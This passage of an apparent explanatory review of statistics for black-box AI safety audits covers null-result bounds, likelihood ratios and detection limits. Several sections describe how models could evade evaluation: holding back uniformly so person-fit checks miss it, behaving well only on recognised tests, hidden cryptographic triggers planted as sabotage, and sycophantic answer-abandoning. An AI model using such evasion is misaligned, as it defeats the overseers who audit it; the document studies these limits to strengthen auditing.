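The samples are small. The exact 95% confidence interval is 59% to nearly 100% for 10 of 11, and 2% to 52% for 2 of 11. The second interval includes the 10% expected from false alarms alone.

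The statistic misses most uniform changes because the chance of passing an item depends only on θ − b and a. The median shift for uniform prompts was 1.69 logits. If a model's level rises by that amount on every item, its answers have exactly the pattern expected at the higher level, so it looks like a system that really is more cautious. In a capability test, a model that held back equally on every item would look like one that really is weaker. The incentive prompt probably also changed which requests the models refused, since the statistic flagged 7 of its 10 uniform runs.

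Comparing a system with its own past results fills much of this gap. A 40-item test, checked against the model's earlier estimated level, flagged 84% of the uniform runs. But this comparison needs a reading from before the model began to behave differently in tests, which an auditor seeing the system for the first time won't have.

A flag is also weak evidence by itself. If 5% of systems were selectively cautious during tests and the statistic flagged 93% of them, about two thirds of all flagged systems would still be ordinary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used prompts to produce the behaviour and warn that models trained to behave this way might be harder to detect.

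### How well the assumptions hold

Item response theory in this form assumes that one trait explains all the answers, which is false across safety benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate level for each of 134 models on each of eight benchmarks and compared the levels. A single factor explained 47% of the variance, and three explained 77%. They consider at least two factors well supported and the third less certain.

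Scores on two benchmarks of harmful requests had correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A system that refuses more can gain on the first two and lose on the third, so the changes partly cancel in an average of the three. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging raised the rank correlation between a 25-item test and the full average from 0.79 to 0.96.

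The evidence is less clear within a single category. Wang and colleagues hid a tenth of their results and compared how well different models predicted them. The one-parameter model predicted best in three categories, and a three-parameter model predicted best on harmful requests. Models with two or three traits did worse in every category, but nine reference systems are too few to estimate such models reliably. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who had far more systems, found that assuming equal discrimination gave a significantly worse fit on all eight benchmarks.

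The theory also assumes that an item is equally difficult for any two systems at the same level. When Wang and colleagues removed one reference model at a time and refitted the scale, the median change in difficulty was 2.5 to 3.6 times what sampling error would produce. At least one item in each category changed in difficulty by more than 10 logits. But the order of the items hardly changed, and the removed model's level moved by at most 0.08 logits.

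This does not show that difficulties are stable across model families, because in all but one case other models from the removed model's family stayed in the reference set. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' cohort includes 36 Qwen models and 19 Mistral models, so it should be possible to roughly compare which requests each family refuses. If the families differ, a person-fit statistic could flag a model because it belongs to an unusual family. A similar problem arises when a judge makes more errors on one system's replies than on another's.

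Finally, for a system at a given level, answers to different items must be independent. Rewordings of the same request break this independence, just as they do in a calibration set. If the 100 items in the earlier example were 10 requests in 10 wordings each, and a system responded the same way to every wording of a request, the standard error at a 50% pass rate would be 0.42 instead of 0.13. Wang and colleagues' search favours requests that have already produced useful items, so its new items may overlap in this way. An auditor can check for this by recalculating the level with one randomly chosen wording of each request.

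## What a null result shows

If a probe flags nothing, the auditor has no rate to correct, but the result can still limit how high the true rate could be. The limit depends on how many independent tests the auditor ran and how likely each was to catch the behaviour.

### The upper bound from zero findings

Take a perfect probe first. If a system misbehaves in a share p of uses, one test comes back clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all come back clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

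(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call the approximation the *rule of three*. Zero findings in 520 tests give an upper bound of 0.57%, or one use in 174.

The exact formula is better for small samples. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested an automated evaluator on 20 components and found no false alarms. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 15% on the false alarm rate, and the exact formula gives 13.9%. The evaluator passed because the researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate a rate of up to 20%. They claim only that the rate is below the bound for components sampled in this way, not that it is zero.

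An imperfect probe with sensitivity s flags each test with probability p × s. The bound then applies to p × s, and dividing by s gives

upper bound on the true rate ≈ 3/(n × s)

If a probe's sensitivity is 0.2, zero findings in 520 tests put an upper bound of 2.9% on the true rate, instead of the 0.57% for a perfectly sensitive probe. The regulator's whole probe has a sensitivity of 0.3, so zero findings in 1,000 tests would put the bound at 1.0%.

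Auditors can only estimate a probe's sensitivity, s, so it is safer to use the lower end of its interval. Suppose a probe finds the behaviour in 12 of 20 positive controls. The exact 95% interval for s starts at 36%. Using that value instead of the observed 60% raises the upper bound on the behaviour's rate after 520 clean tests from 1.0% to 1.6%. Because both the sensitivity and the rate are uncertain, the 1.6% bound holds with at least 92.5% confidence rather than 95%.

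The formula ignores false alarms, which makes it slightly conservative, because false alarms make a clean run less likely. But a probe with a specificity of 0.99 should raise about five false alarms in 520 tests, and has only a 0.5% chance of raising none. An auditor who gets no flags from such a probe should check that it was working.

A zero can also come from how the auditor samples replies. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) measured how often models abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They point out that a model that does this in 20% of attempts will usually keep its answer, so a test that records only the model's most likely reply will show a rate of 0%. They instead took 20 random replies to each question.

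### How much a clean run should change an auditor's mind

An upper bound does not tell the auditor how strongly a clean run favours one view of the system over another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out. The paper is a preprint from the research group of a security company, APIsec, and its mathematics is simple enough to check by hand. It compares two hypotheses, that the system is unsafe and that it is acceptable, using two rates:

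- q1 is the probability that one trial of the procedure finds harm if the system is unsafe.
- q0 is the probability that one trial finds harm if the system is acceptable.

The *likelihood ratio* of a clean run is the probability of that run for an unsafe system divided by its probability for an acceptable one. For n independent trials,

likelihood ratio = [(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n

The new odds that the system is unsafe are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.5 halves them. Kaur also expresses the evidence in *bits*, each of which halves the odds.

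| Procedure | Trials | q1 | q0 | Likelihood ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 520 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Fixed prompts | 520 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 3.78 |
| Adaptive campaign | 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 3.17 |
| Adaptive campaign | 5 | 90% | 85% | 0.13 | 2.92 |

In an *adaptive campaign*, a tester changes each attempt in response to the last. Kaur chose the campaign rates as illustrations, not as estimates for any real method.

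A null result in the first row is almost no evidence that the system is acceptable. An auditor who started out thinking the system equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable would still put the chance that it was unsafe at 44% after 520 clean prompts. A single clean campaign in the third row would lower that chance from 50% to 10%. At the first row's rates, it would take about 4,400 clean fixed prompts to lower it as much.

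The last two rows show why an attack success rate cannot give a null result its weight. Both procedures find harm in 90% of attempts on an unsafe system. But the procedure in the last row also "succeeds" against 85% of acceptable systems, perhaps because its judge raises false alarms or because some of its requests are harmless. Its failure is therefore nearly as surprising for an acceptable system as for an unsafe one, and five clean campaigns carry less evidence than one clean campaign in the row above. If q1 and q0 were both 90%, a clean run would carry no evidence at all. (A caption in the paper says that the two procedures differ by two orders of magnitude, but its own figures give a factor of about five per campaign.)

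Measuring q1 requires a system known to be unsafe, and measuring q0 requires one known to be acceptable. AuditBench supplies only the unsafe kind. Its agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat. Even if the agent never attributed a planted behaviour to a system that lacked it, one failed run would lower the probability that the behaviour is present from 50% to only 39%.

If a set of fixed prompts produces no false alarms, q1 and q0 are the two true rates multiplied by the probe's sensitivity. In the second row of the table, the probe is perfect and a clean run cuts the odds by a factor of about 14. With a sensitivity of 0.2, q1 and q0 fall to 0.2% and 0.1%, and the same clean run cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.7.

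### What counts as one trial

An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last reply, has run one campaign, which counts as a single trial because the prompts are not independent. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first campaign. Kaur thinks the formula is most likely to be misused in the evaluator's favour by counting the prompts within a campaign as separate trials. When each campaign counts as one trial, five campaigns that find nothing put an upper bound of 45% on the chance that another such campaign would succeed against the same system. With only one such campaign, the upper bound is 95%.

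Repetition also helps only if a later campaign could succeed where the first one failed. Suppose a method always works on 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, and never works on the others. Its q1 and q0 are still 90% and 10%, but five clean campaigns provide the same 3.17 bits of evidence as one. If each campaign instead had an independent chance of success at those rates, five would provide 15.85 bits. Using different methods, not just different operators, can reduce the risk that every campaign misses the same unsafe systems.

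Rewordings of the same fixed prompt are not independent either. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. If 520 prompts come in families of 25 and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 3.4 and the *effective sample size* is about 153. The upper bound from a run with no failures rises from 0.57% to about 2.0%. Kaur considers this a rough approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between families. For the same numbers, that model gives a bound of about 1.2%.

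The unit of counting must also match the claim. Kaur's example is the Claude 2 model card. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that 4 of the prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This count supports an estimate of the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, but not of the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users encounter.

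### When a clean run is strong evidence

A clean run is strong evidence that a system is acceptable when an unsafe system would very probably have failed and an acceptable one would probably have passed. The chance that an unsafe system fails depends on how common the behaviour is in that system, how many tests the auditor runs and how sensitive the probe is. The table gives the probability that a system passes every test, assuming independent tests and no false alarms.

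| True rate | 520 tests, sensitivity 1 | 520 tests, sensitivity 0.2 | 2,100 tests, sensitivity 1 | 2,100 tests, sensitivity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 35% | below 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 59% | 90% | 12% | 66% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 99% | 81% | 96% |

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a sensitive probe finds nothing in any of them, a harm rate of 1% is hard to believe. Existing public tests are large enough for behaviours this common, and Kaur argues against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. The same null result would do little to rule out a harm rate of 0.01%.

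The number of tests an auditor needs depends on how far the odds must fall. The next table, based on Kaur's figures, assumes a perfect probe and an acceptable rate that is half the unsafe rate.

| Unsafe rate | Tests to halve the odds | Tests to cut them tenfold | Tests to cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
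| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

A probe with a sensitivity of 0.2 needs about five times as many tests in every cell. The required reduction in the odds that a system is unsafe depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system would do a hundred times as much harm as delaying an acceptable one, and the system is initially as likely to be unsafe as acceptable, the odds must fall a hundredfold before release is the better choice.

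Kaur's two theorems restate this arithmetic as a boundary. Let N be the largest feasible number of independent tests, τ the likelihood ratio the auditor requires, and r the acceptable rate divided by the unsafe rate. The boundary is at an unsafe rate of about

ln(1/τ) / [N(1 − r)]

This is the lowest rate at which a feasible number of clean tests is enough. With N = 100,000, τ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, it is 0.0014%, or about one use in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger is rarer than this, and the limit of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets. The result also holds only for a given way of eliciting and scoring harm. An auditor facing a very rare behaviour will therefore usually gain more from a procedure that separates unsafe systems from acceptable ones than from more prompts of the same kind.

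The paper also claims that a clean run outweighs a single reproduced failure when harm is common enough, which for 520 prompts means an unsafe rate above 0.133%. This is true of the amount of evidence, but a single failure points towards an unsafe system only when the unsafe rate is below about 0.267%. Above that, it is evidence that the system is acceptable. At 1%, for example, an unsafe system should fail about five times in 520 prompts and an acceptable one between two and three times, so a single failure is more likely from the acceptable system. A clean run therefore outweighs a failure pointing the other way only when the unsafe rate is between 0.133% and 0.267%. A reproduced failure also establishes that the system can produce the harmful output, which a clean run on other prompts does not refute.

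Finally, a clean run bounds the rate only in the population that the tests represent. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from ordinary use and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks represent ordinary use poorly, but it does not show how well they represent real attacks.

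### "No effect found" and "effect excluded"

When an auditor compares two systems or two conditions, a null result means that the readings do not differ significantly. How much this shows depends on the *minimum detectable difference*, the smallest true difference that the test would find with a stated probability, usually 80%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates it as

minimum detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × standard error

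An observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the usual 5% level. The true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger for the test to reach that level 80% of the time.

Suppose the regulator runs 1,000 tests on each of two chatbots, and the probe flags about 5% of replies from each. The standard error of the difference is just under 1 point, so the minimum detectable difference between the readings is 2.7 points. Because the probe's J is 0.29, the two true rates would have to differ by about 9.4 points for the regulator to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference.

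Comparing two systems takes far more tests than bounding the rate of one. By Kaur's figures, 299 clean tests with a perfect probe are enough to bound the harm rate at 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a system with a 0.5% rate and one with a 1% rate, an auditor needs about 3,679 tests of each, even when looking for a difference in only one direction. Asking for several answers to each question can reduce the smallest difference the auditor can detect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a worked example by Miller in which it fell from 13.2% to 7.5%.

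How much a null result shows depends on how the minimum detectable difference compares with the size of effect that could occur. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) tested whether telling AI agents to act strategically improved the accuracy of a market in which they traded. In one setting, the study could detect a change as small as 0.36 in a typical error of 0.69, so finding no effect was informative. In an easier setting, the smallest detectable change was 0.38 but the typical error was only 0.28, so even eliminating the error would have been too small a change to detect reliably.

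A difference below the minimum detectable difference can still be significant by luck. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, one comparison had a minimum of 0.222 standard deviations and an observed difference of 0.214, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. A non-significant result also doesn't exclude every difference above the minimum. An estimate can be almost 1.96 standard errors from zero without being significant, and its 95% interval then extends to about 3.9 standard errors, well beyond the minimum of 2.8. The minimum detectable difference is mainly useful for planning a test, while the confidence interval shows which differences the results exclude.

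*PresenceBench* (2026) reports that models failed a basic safety check in 6 of 72 cases with an added policy for adapting to the user's state, compared with 1 of 72 without it. The difference is not significant, and the paper does not claim that the policy reduces safety. But the result does not show that the policy is safe either, because the 95% interval runs from 0.6 percentage points fewer failures with the policy to 15.7 points more.

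Gupta and colleagues separate the two kinds of null result in their study of models that give in to objections. They tested whether it matters if an instruction about answer format appears in the original question or in the user's later objection. When a small model, Qwen3-4B, answered 196 questions in its own words, moving the instruction changed the rate of giving in by 0.7 points. They could exclude an effect larger than 4.5 points in either direction, a limit they had set beforehand. On 36 multiple-choice questions, the change for the same model was −7.8 points, but they could exclude only effects larger than 15.2 points, so they called the result unresolved. When they repeated the multiple-choice test with a higher-precision version of the model, the change was −11.1 points and just significant (p = 0.0455). This would have contradicted the first multiple-choice result if they had reported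 it as "no effect".

### Two inconclusive results out of four

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) estimates how reliably a language model facing uncertainty chooses the option with the highest expected value, given the beliefs and preferences that its choices suggest. The measure, α, is zero for random choice and rises as the choices become more consistent. Helzner tested whether α falls at higher *temperature*, the setting that controls the randomness of a model's output. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose which insurance claims to investigate and which gambles to take. Each model made about 300 choices per task at each of five temperatures. The table gives the change in α per unit of temperature, with 90% intervals in brackets.

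| Model | Insurance claims | Gambles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) |

Helzner calls the two Claude results inconclusive. Both intervals include zero and the effect found for GPT-4o on the same task, so the data are consistent with temperature having no effect on Claude's choices or an effect as large as GPT-4o's. They therefore don't establish that temperature affects GPT-4o's choices but not Claude's. A direct comparison on the insurance task gives an 82% probability that GPT-4o's decline is steeper, which suggests a difference but is far from settling the question.

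For Claude's insurance choices, Helzner put the smallest detectable decline at about 36, twelve times the observed 2.9 and larger than GPT-4o's 24.6. An estimate of that size would just meet the study's standard of evidence. Because estimates fall above or below the true value, the study would detect a true decline of 36 only about half the time. To have the usual 80% chance of detection, a decline would have to be about 55. Helzner did not calculate a minimum for Claude's gambles and relied on the wide interval instead.

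### Checking the instrument before reporting a null

A large sample does not help if the instrument could not have detected the effect. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) proposes checks to make before reporting that something is absent. Most of the paper's instruments read a model's internal activations, which a black-box auditor cannot access, but the checks also suit behavioural probes.

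The main check compares the measurement of interest with the lowest possible reading, the reading expected by chance, and the readings of positive controls. The measurement can be interpreted only if the positive controls score clearly above chance. In one case they scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the threshold of 0.557 set from random comparisons. A low score in that case could not show that anything was absent, because the instrument also gave low scores to things known to be present.

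Reblitz-Richardson also recommends calculating the minimum detectable difference before running an experiment and stating it in the same sentence as any null result. If no feasible sample would reveal the effect, the researcher should change the instrument. When a broken instrument might explain a puzzling result, the paper suggests checking whether the same intervention changes another outcome it should affect.

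In a behavioural example from the paper, the researcher inserted text at the start of the reasoning of an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, to test whether this could change which requests it refused. Text suggesting that a request was harmful made the model refuse all 7 harmless requests, but text suggesting that a request was harmless did not make it comply with any of 7 harmful ones. This looked like evidence that the model's reasoning could push it only towards refusal.

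But zero in seven is compatible with a true rate as high as 35%. The model also already refused these harmful requests very firmly, so a weak push might not have shown up. In a later test with a series of increasingly strong texts, the strongest made the model comply with 6 of 10 harmful requests, and with 5 of 10 when the researcher repeated the test on the same requests. These higher rates do not contradict the 35% bound, which applied only to the weaker text used in the first test.

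The proposal comes from one research programme, which tried each check on only one or two models. The proposal also includes only the failures the programme caught, so Reblitz-Richardson cannot say how many false nulls the checks would miss.

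## Differences that a probe cannot reveal

More tests can turn a weak null result into a strong one, but only if the tests could have revealed the behaviour. For example, the health chatbot's combined reading of about 1% fits true averages from about 1% to 10%. No number of tests of the same kind would narrow that range, so the true average is not *identifiable* from the combined reading. Separate readings for each type of request would make it identifiable.

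An auditor with too little data has a wide interval, which narrows with more tests. If the data are of the wrong kind, the interval eventually stops narrowing, and the auditor then has to change the tests, find other evidence or report the interval.

### A trigger that is rare in tests and common in use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong an auditor can be when a system's danger depends on a *trigger*, a feature of the input that appears far more often in real use than in tests. The argument has four premises:

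- The system behaves dangerously only when the input contains the trigger.
- The trigger appears in at most a share ε of tests and at least a share δ of real uses.
- On every other input, the system's outputs are exactly those of a safe system.
- The auditor draws m tests at random from the test population and has no sample of real use.

All m tests miss the trigger with probability of at least (1 − ε)^m. The safe and unsafe systems then produce identical records, so the auditor has to give the same estimate for both. But their expected losses in real use differ by at least δL, where L is the difference in loss between triggered and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava proves that, for at least one of the two systems, any method of estimation has an expected error of at least

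(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

Suppose the trigger appears in one test in 10,000 (ε = 0.0001) and one use in ten (δ = 0.1), and harm occurs whenever the trigger appears and never otherwise (L = 1). The chance that none of 1,000 tests contains the trigger is 90.5%. The bound is 0.025 × 0.905 = 0.023, so the estimated harm rate is off by at least 2.3 percentage points on average for one of the systems.

A direct calculation gives a larger minimum error than the published bound. If the tests miss the trigger, the auditor's estimate is the same for a system that does harm in 10% of uses and one that never does. The errors for the two systems then add up to at least 10 points, so they average at least 5. Multiplying by 0.905 gives 4.5 points. The published bound is half as large because the proof counts an error only when the estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint.

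An auditor needs about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. If the probe catches only 60% of triggered harm, the auditor needs about 50,000 tests for the same chance of flagging that harm. A random sample of 29 real conversations would also have a 95% chance of containing the trigger.

Even an auditor who found the trigger in a test would not know how often the system causes harm in use. The theorem considers only two possible systems, so a single triggered reply shows which one the auditor has. In practice, an auditor would learn from testing that about one test in 10,000 goes wrong, but would need data on real use to learn that one conversation in ten contains the trigger.

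### How well the premises hold

Srivastava gives two examples, a language model that receives few toxic messages in testing but many in use, and a self-driving car tested mostly without snow and then driven in a snowy region. Such triggers are plausible and can arise without anyone hiding anything. But an auditor can also anticipate them and choose to test 500 snowy journeys, whereas random sampling would take about five million tests to include that many if one journey in 10,000 were snowy. The argument is most worrying for triggers that nobody thinks to test.

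The premise that the system otherwise behaves exactly like a safe one is harder to satisfy. If a system also misbehaves occasionally on inputs that resemble the trigger, the auditor has more chances to notice. Srivastava says the bounds describe worst-case systems and do not imply that ordinary trained models contain such triggers.

The bound above does not cover an auditor who chooses each query in light of earlier replies. Srivastava has a second theorem for this case, in which the trigger is scattered at random over all possible inputs, so every query has the same chance ε of hitting it, however the auditor chooses. The minimum error is then (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is 0.002 percentage points in the example, about a thousand times smaller than the first bound. It is this small because a randomly scattered trigger is expected to be as rare in real use as in tests, so the system does little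 harm. If a trigger is common in use, the inputs that contain it usually share some feature, and an adaptive auditor can search for that feature.

Srivastava needs a cryptographic secret to make a trigger that is common in use but that no practical search would find. Someone in the deployment environment uses the secret to construct the inputs that set off the harmful behaviour. This describes deliberate sabotage, not an accidental fault. The result also depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and it fails if the auditor can compute which inputs match the trigger.

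The bound describes the worst case, so it shows that clean tests cannot guarantee safety but not how often they mislead. If one system in 100 had the trigger in the example, an auditor who always estimated a harm rate of zero would be wrong by 10 percentage points for that system but by 0.1 points on average.

The paper is a single-author preprint. Its first bound uses a standard method and is easy to check by hand, but its extension to triggers that only partly change behaviour is unreliable. For adaptive auditors, the extended formula gives zero when the trigger changes behaviour completely, although it should give the original bound.

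### When the test itself is the cue

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers *evaluation awareness*, which means that a system's behaviour depends on any information correlated with being tested. A system can respond to the usual format of a test as it responds to any other pattern in its input, so evaluation awareness doesn't require intent.

In a simple simulation, an agent has to cross a grid without stepping in lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails, but only half of the later layouts do. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while a second takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. Across 100,000 runs per agent in each condition, the first failed in 0.009% of tests and the second in 0.008%. On the later layouts, the first failed in 0.024% of runs and the second in 48%. Removing the guardrails from some tests would immediately separate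 the two agents, which no number of runs on the original test layouts would do.

Under Santos-Grueiro's theorem, tests cannot distinguish two systems that behave identically in everything the tests cover and differently elsewhere. The assumption of identical behavior under testing already contains most of this conclusion. The theorem is stronger than Srivastava's claim in that running more of the same tests never helps, but weaker in that it gives neither the size of the error nor the chance that such a pair of systems exists.

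A second result in the paper, more useful to an auditor, is that a system's behaviour can differ between testing and use only to the extent that the input reveals which is taking place. If tests and real uses are equally common and the system could guess correctly at most 60% of the time, its rate of misbehaviour can differ by at most about 20 percentage points. If it could do no better than a coin toss, the rates must be equal. More realistic tests therefore limit the possible difference even if the auditor does not know which cue a system might respond to.

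To show that such systems can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to output one label when its instructions indicated an evaluation and another when they indicated deployment. The model was always correct with the wording used in training. With reworded instructions, it gave the correct label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, including only one of the 1,440 meant to signal deployment. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce such a switch and that the switch can be fragile, but it provides no evidence about how often one arises when nobody trains for it.

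### How added tests shrink the set of explanations

An auditor can also fail to separate two explanations when the system has no trigger or evaluation awareness. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues, 2026) studies tests that change one input to see whether a system uses it. In the experiment, models estimate the speed of a falling droplet from a video. The answer depends on how far the droplet moves in the picture, the scale of a ruler beside it and the frame rate stated in the prompt.

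If the researchers relabel the ruler so that each mark stands for twice the distance, the speed the model reports should double. If it stays the same, the model may not be using the ruler, or it may give the same answer for every input. The table shows how the reported speed should change for four possible systems.

| System | Ruler scale doubled | Picture enlarged twofold, ruler labels unchanged | Stated frame rate doubled |
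|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all three inputs | ×2 | ×1 | ×2 |
| Ignores only the ruler | ×1 | ×2 | ×2 |
| Ignores only the frame rate | ×2 | ×1 | ×1 |
| Always gives the same answer | ×1 | ×1 | ×1 |

Neither a system that ignores only the ruler nor one that always gives the same answer would respond to a change in the ruler's scale, so making the change tenfold instead of twofold would not tell them apart. The auditor can distinguish them by enlarging the picture, but has to change the frame rate to tell whether a system uses all three inputs or ignores the frame rate.

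Khanbayov and colleagues prove a general rule for systems whose output is a constant multiplied by powers of the inputs. Each input has an exponent θ that measures how strongly the output depends on it, and an exponent of 0 means that the system ignores it. If a test multiplies the three inputs by a₁, a₂ and a₃, and the output changes by a factor r, then

ln r = θ₁ ln a₁ + θ₂ ln a₂ + θ₃ ln a₃

Each test therefore gives one linear equation in three unknowns. Before any tests, the possible explanations fill a three-dimensional space. One test reduces them to a plane, a second independent test reduces the plane to a line, and a third leaves a single point. A test whose equation already follows from the others rules out no further explanations. A system with n inputs needs at least n independent tests.

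A chatbot that refuses every harmful request in a test may recognise harm, or it may refuse everything. Adding a few harmless requests would show which explanation is right, whereas adding more harmful ones would not. Unlike an auditor facing an unknown trigger, an auditor testing refusals can work out in advance which explanations the planned tests cannot distinguish and which extra test would separate them.

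Khanbayov and colleagues also calculate a *blind baseline*, the best score a system could get while ignoring the input being tested. They showed the models three ruler scales equally often and asked for the scale, accepting answers within 10%. A system that ignores the ruler can be right at most a third of the time, as long as nothing else reveals the scale. A score of 30% would therefore not be evidence that a model reads the ruler.

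The three models tested scored 0 out of 243, 1 out of 240 and 0 out of 243. They mostly gave round values, such as 1 millimetre per mark, that matched none of the ruler scales shown. When the researchers told the same models to ignore the video and always report one of the correct values, each scored exactly one third, much higher than when answering normally.

The researchers ran all three kinds of test on only one model. Its answers implied an exponent of +0.33 for the ruler when they halved the scale and −0.31 when they doubled it. No single exponent fits both, so the model falls outside the family that the rule covers. The blind baseline does not depend on the model belonging to that family. All 27 video clips came from one laboratory set-up.

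### When past behaviour leaves future choices open

An observer who knows exactly how a system behaves in one setting may still be unable to predict its choices in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers a system that always chooses the option with the best expected outcome according to its own model of the world. The paper assumes that this model correctly predicts the effects of the system's actions in the setting where the observer watches it.

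In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the observed data, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. Treatment A works for all of these patients, and B for half. In the new setting, a second drug gives every patient this blood pressure. Nobody has observed how either treatment would work for the other 60% once they have it.

In the new setting, A would work for 40% of patients if it failed for all of the other 60%, and for everyone if it worked for all of them. B would work for between 20% and 80% of patients. A could therefore be up to 40 percentage points worse than B or up to 80 points better. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that both fit everything the observer has seen, but the system would choose A under one and B under the other.

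By the first theorem, an observer can rule out a choice if some alternative is better even under the assumptions least favourable to that alternative. Ruling out a choice is easier if the new conditions were already common in the data. If 90% of patients had already had the relevant blood pressure, the range for the difference between A and B would be 20 points wide instead of 120.

### Reporting a range

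An auditor can treat an uncertain sensitivity in the same way, by reporting every true rate that fits the evidence. Suppose a probe raises no false alarms, its sensitivity is between 0.3 and 0.9, and the reading is 1%. The true rate is then between 1.1% (1%/0.9) and 3.3% (1%/0.3). Sampling error widens this range, as the table shows.

| Tests | 95% interval for the reading | Range for the true rate |
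|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5–1.8% | 0.5–6.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.8–1.2% | 0.9–4.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.9–1.1% | 1.0–3.5% |
| Unlimited | 1% | 1.1–3.3% |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tests helps a great deal, but after that the auditor would do better to spend the money on measuring sensitivity. The auditor should report both ends of the range rather than the midpoint of 2.2%, because the data give no reason to favour the middle. With 10,000 tests, the range is enough to show that the system meets a limit of 5%, but no number of tests would show whether it meets a limit of 2%.

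The auditor should also include uncertainty about false alarms. If specificity could be anywhere from 99.5% to 100%, the lower end of the last range falls from 1.1% to 0.6%, and the upper end stays at 3.3%.

The ratio between two systems' true rates can be more certain than either rate. Suppose a probe gives a reading of 1% for system A and 2% for system B, with no false alarms. If the probe is equally sensitive to both, B's true rate is twice A's, whatever the sensitivity. If the sensitivity can differ between the two systems, anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, B's true rate could be anything from two thirds of A's to six times A's.

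### When sensitivity depends on the target

Evaluation awareness is one reason a probe may work better on one system than another. If a system recognises a fifth of the tests and behaves well on them, a probe with a sensitivity of 0.6 catches 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of cases. At a true rate of 10%, the reading falls from 6% to 4.8%. An auditor who divides 4.8% by the original 0.6 reports a true rate of 8%.

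This also affects comparisons over time. Suppose one version of a chatbot recognises 10% of the tests and the next recognises 50%, while the true rate stays at 10%. The reading falls from 5.4% to 3.0%, and the new version looks much safer even though it behaves the same in real use.

The calculation assumes that the recognised tests were no more likely than others to reveal the behaviour. But tests that are easier to recognise may also be more likely to provoke harmful replies. If the recognised fifth of the tests would have produced half of the harmful replies, sensitivity falls to 0.3.

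A positive control can reveal the loss of sensitivity only if it recognises tests about as often as the target does. Person-fit statistics can detect some selective changes in behaviour, but they usually miss a system that becomes more cautious on every test. If the auditor can establish only that the system recognises at most half of the tests, and that the recognised tests are otherwise typical, sensitivity lies between 0.3 and 0.6. A reading of 1% then means a true rate between 1.7% and 3.3%. If the system might recognise every test, the reading sets no upper limit on misbehaviour in real use.

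### Checking a second source

The company can also change what the auditor sees. Some regulators examine online platforms through a dedicated interface that the platform provides, and the platform could connect this interface to a different system from the one its users get. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026) shows that an auditor with no other source cannot detect this if the answers satisfy the fairness test. Sending more queries does not help, because they only measure the substituted system more precisely.

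One remedy is a *two-source audit*, which compares the official interface with a source that the platform does not control. That source could be the ordinary product, provided the platform can't recognise the auditor there. Researchers found discrepancies between TikTok's official interface for researchers and its public one during the 2024 European elections.

The two sources need not match perfectly. In the researchers' simulation, a system predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 and gives women a positive result only 24% as often as men. The official interface hides this disparity by changing some of the women's results. The interface records gender directly, but the auditor has to infer it from first names in the public source, a method that is correct 94.2% of the time. Some mismatches therefore occur even if the platform is honest.

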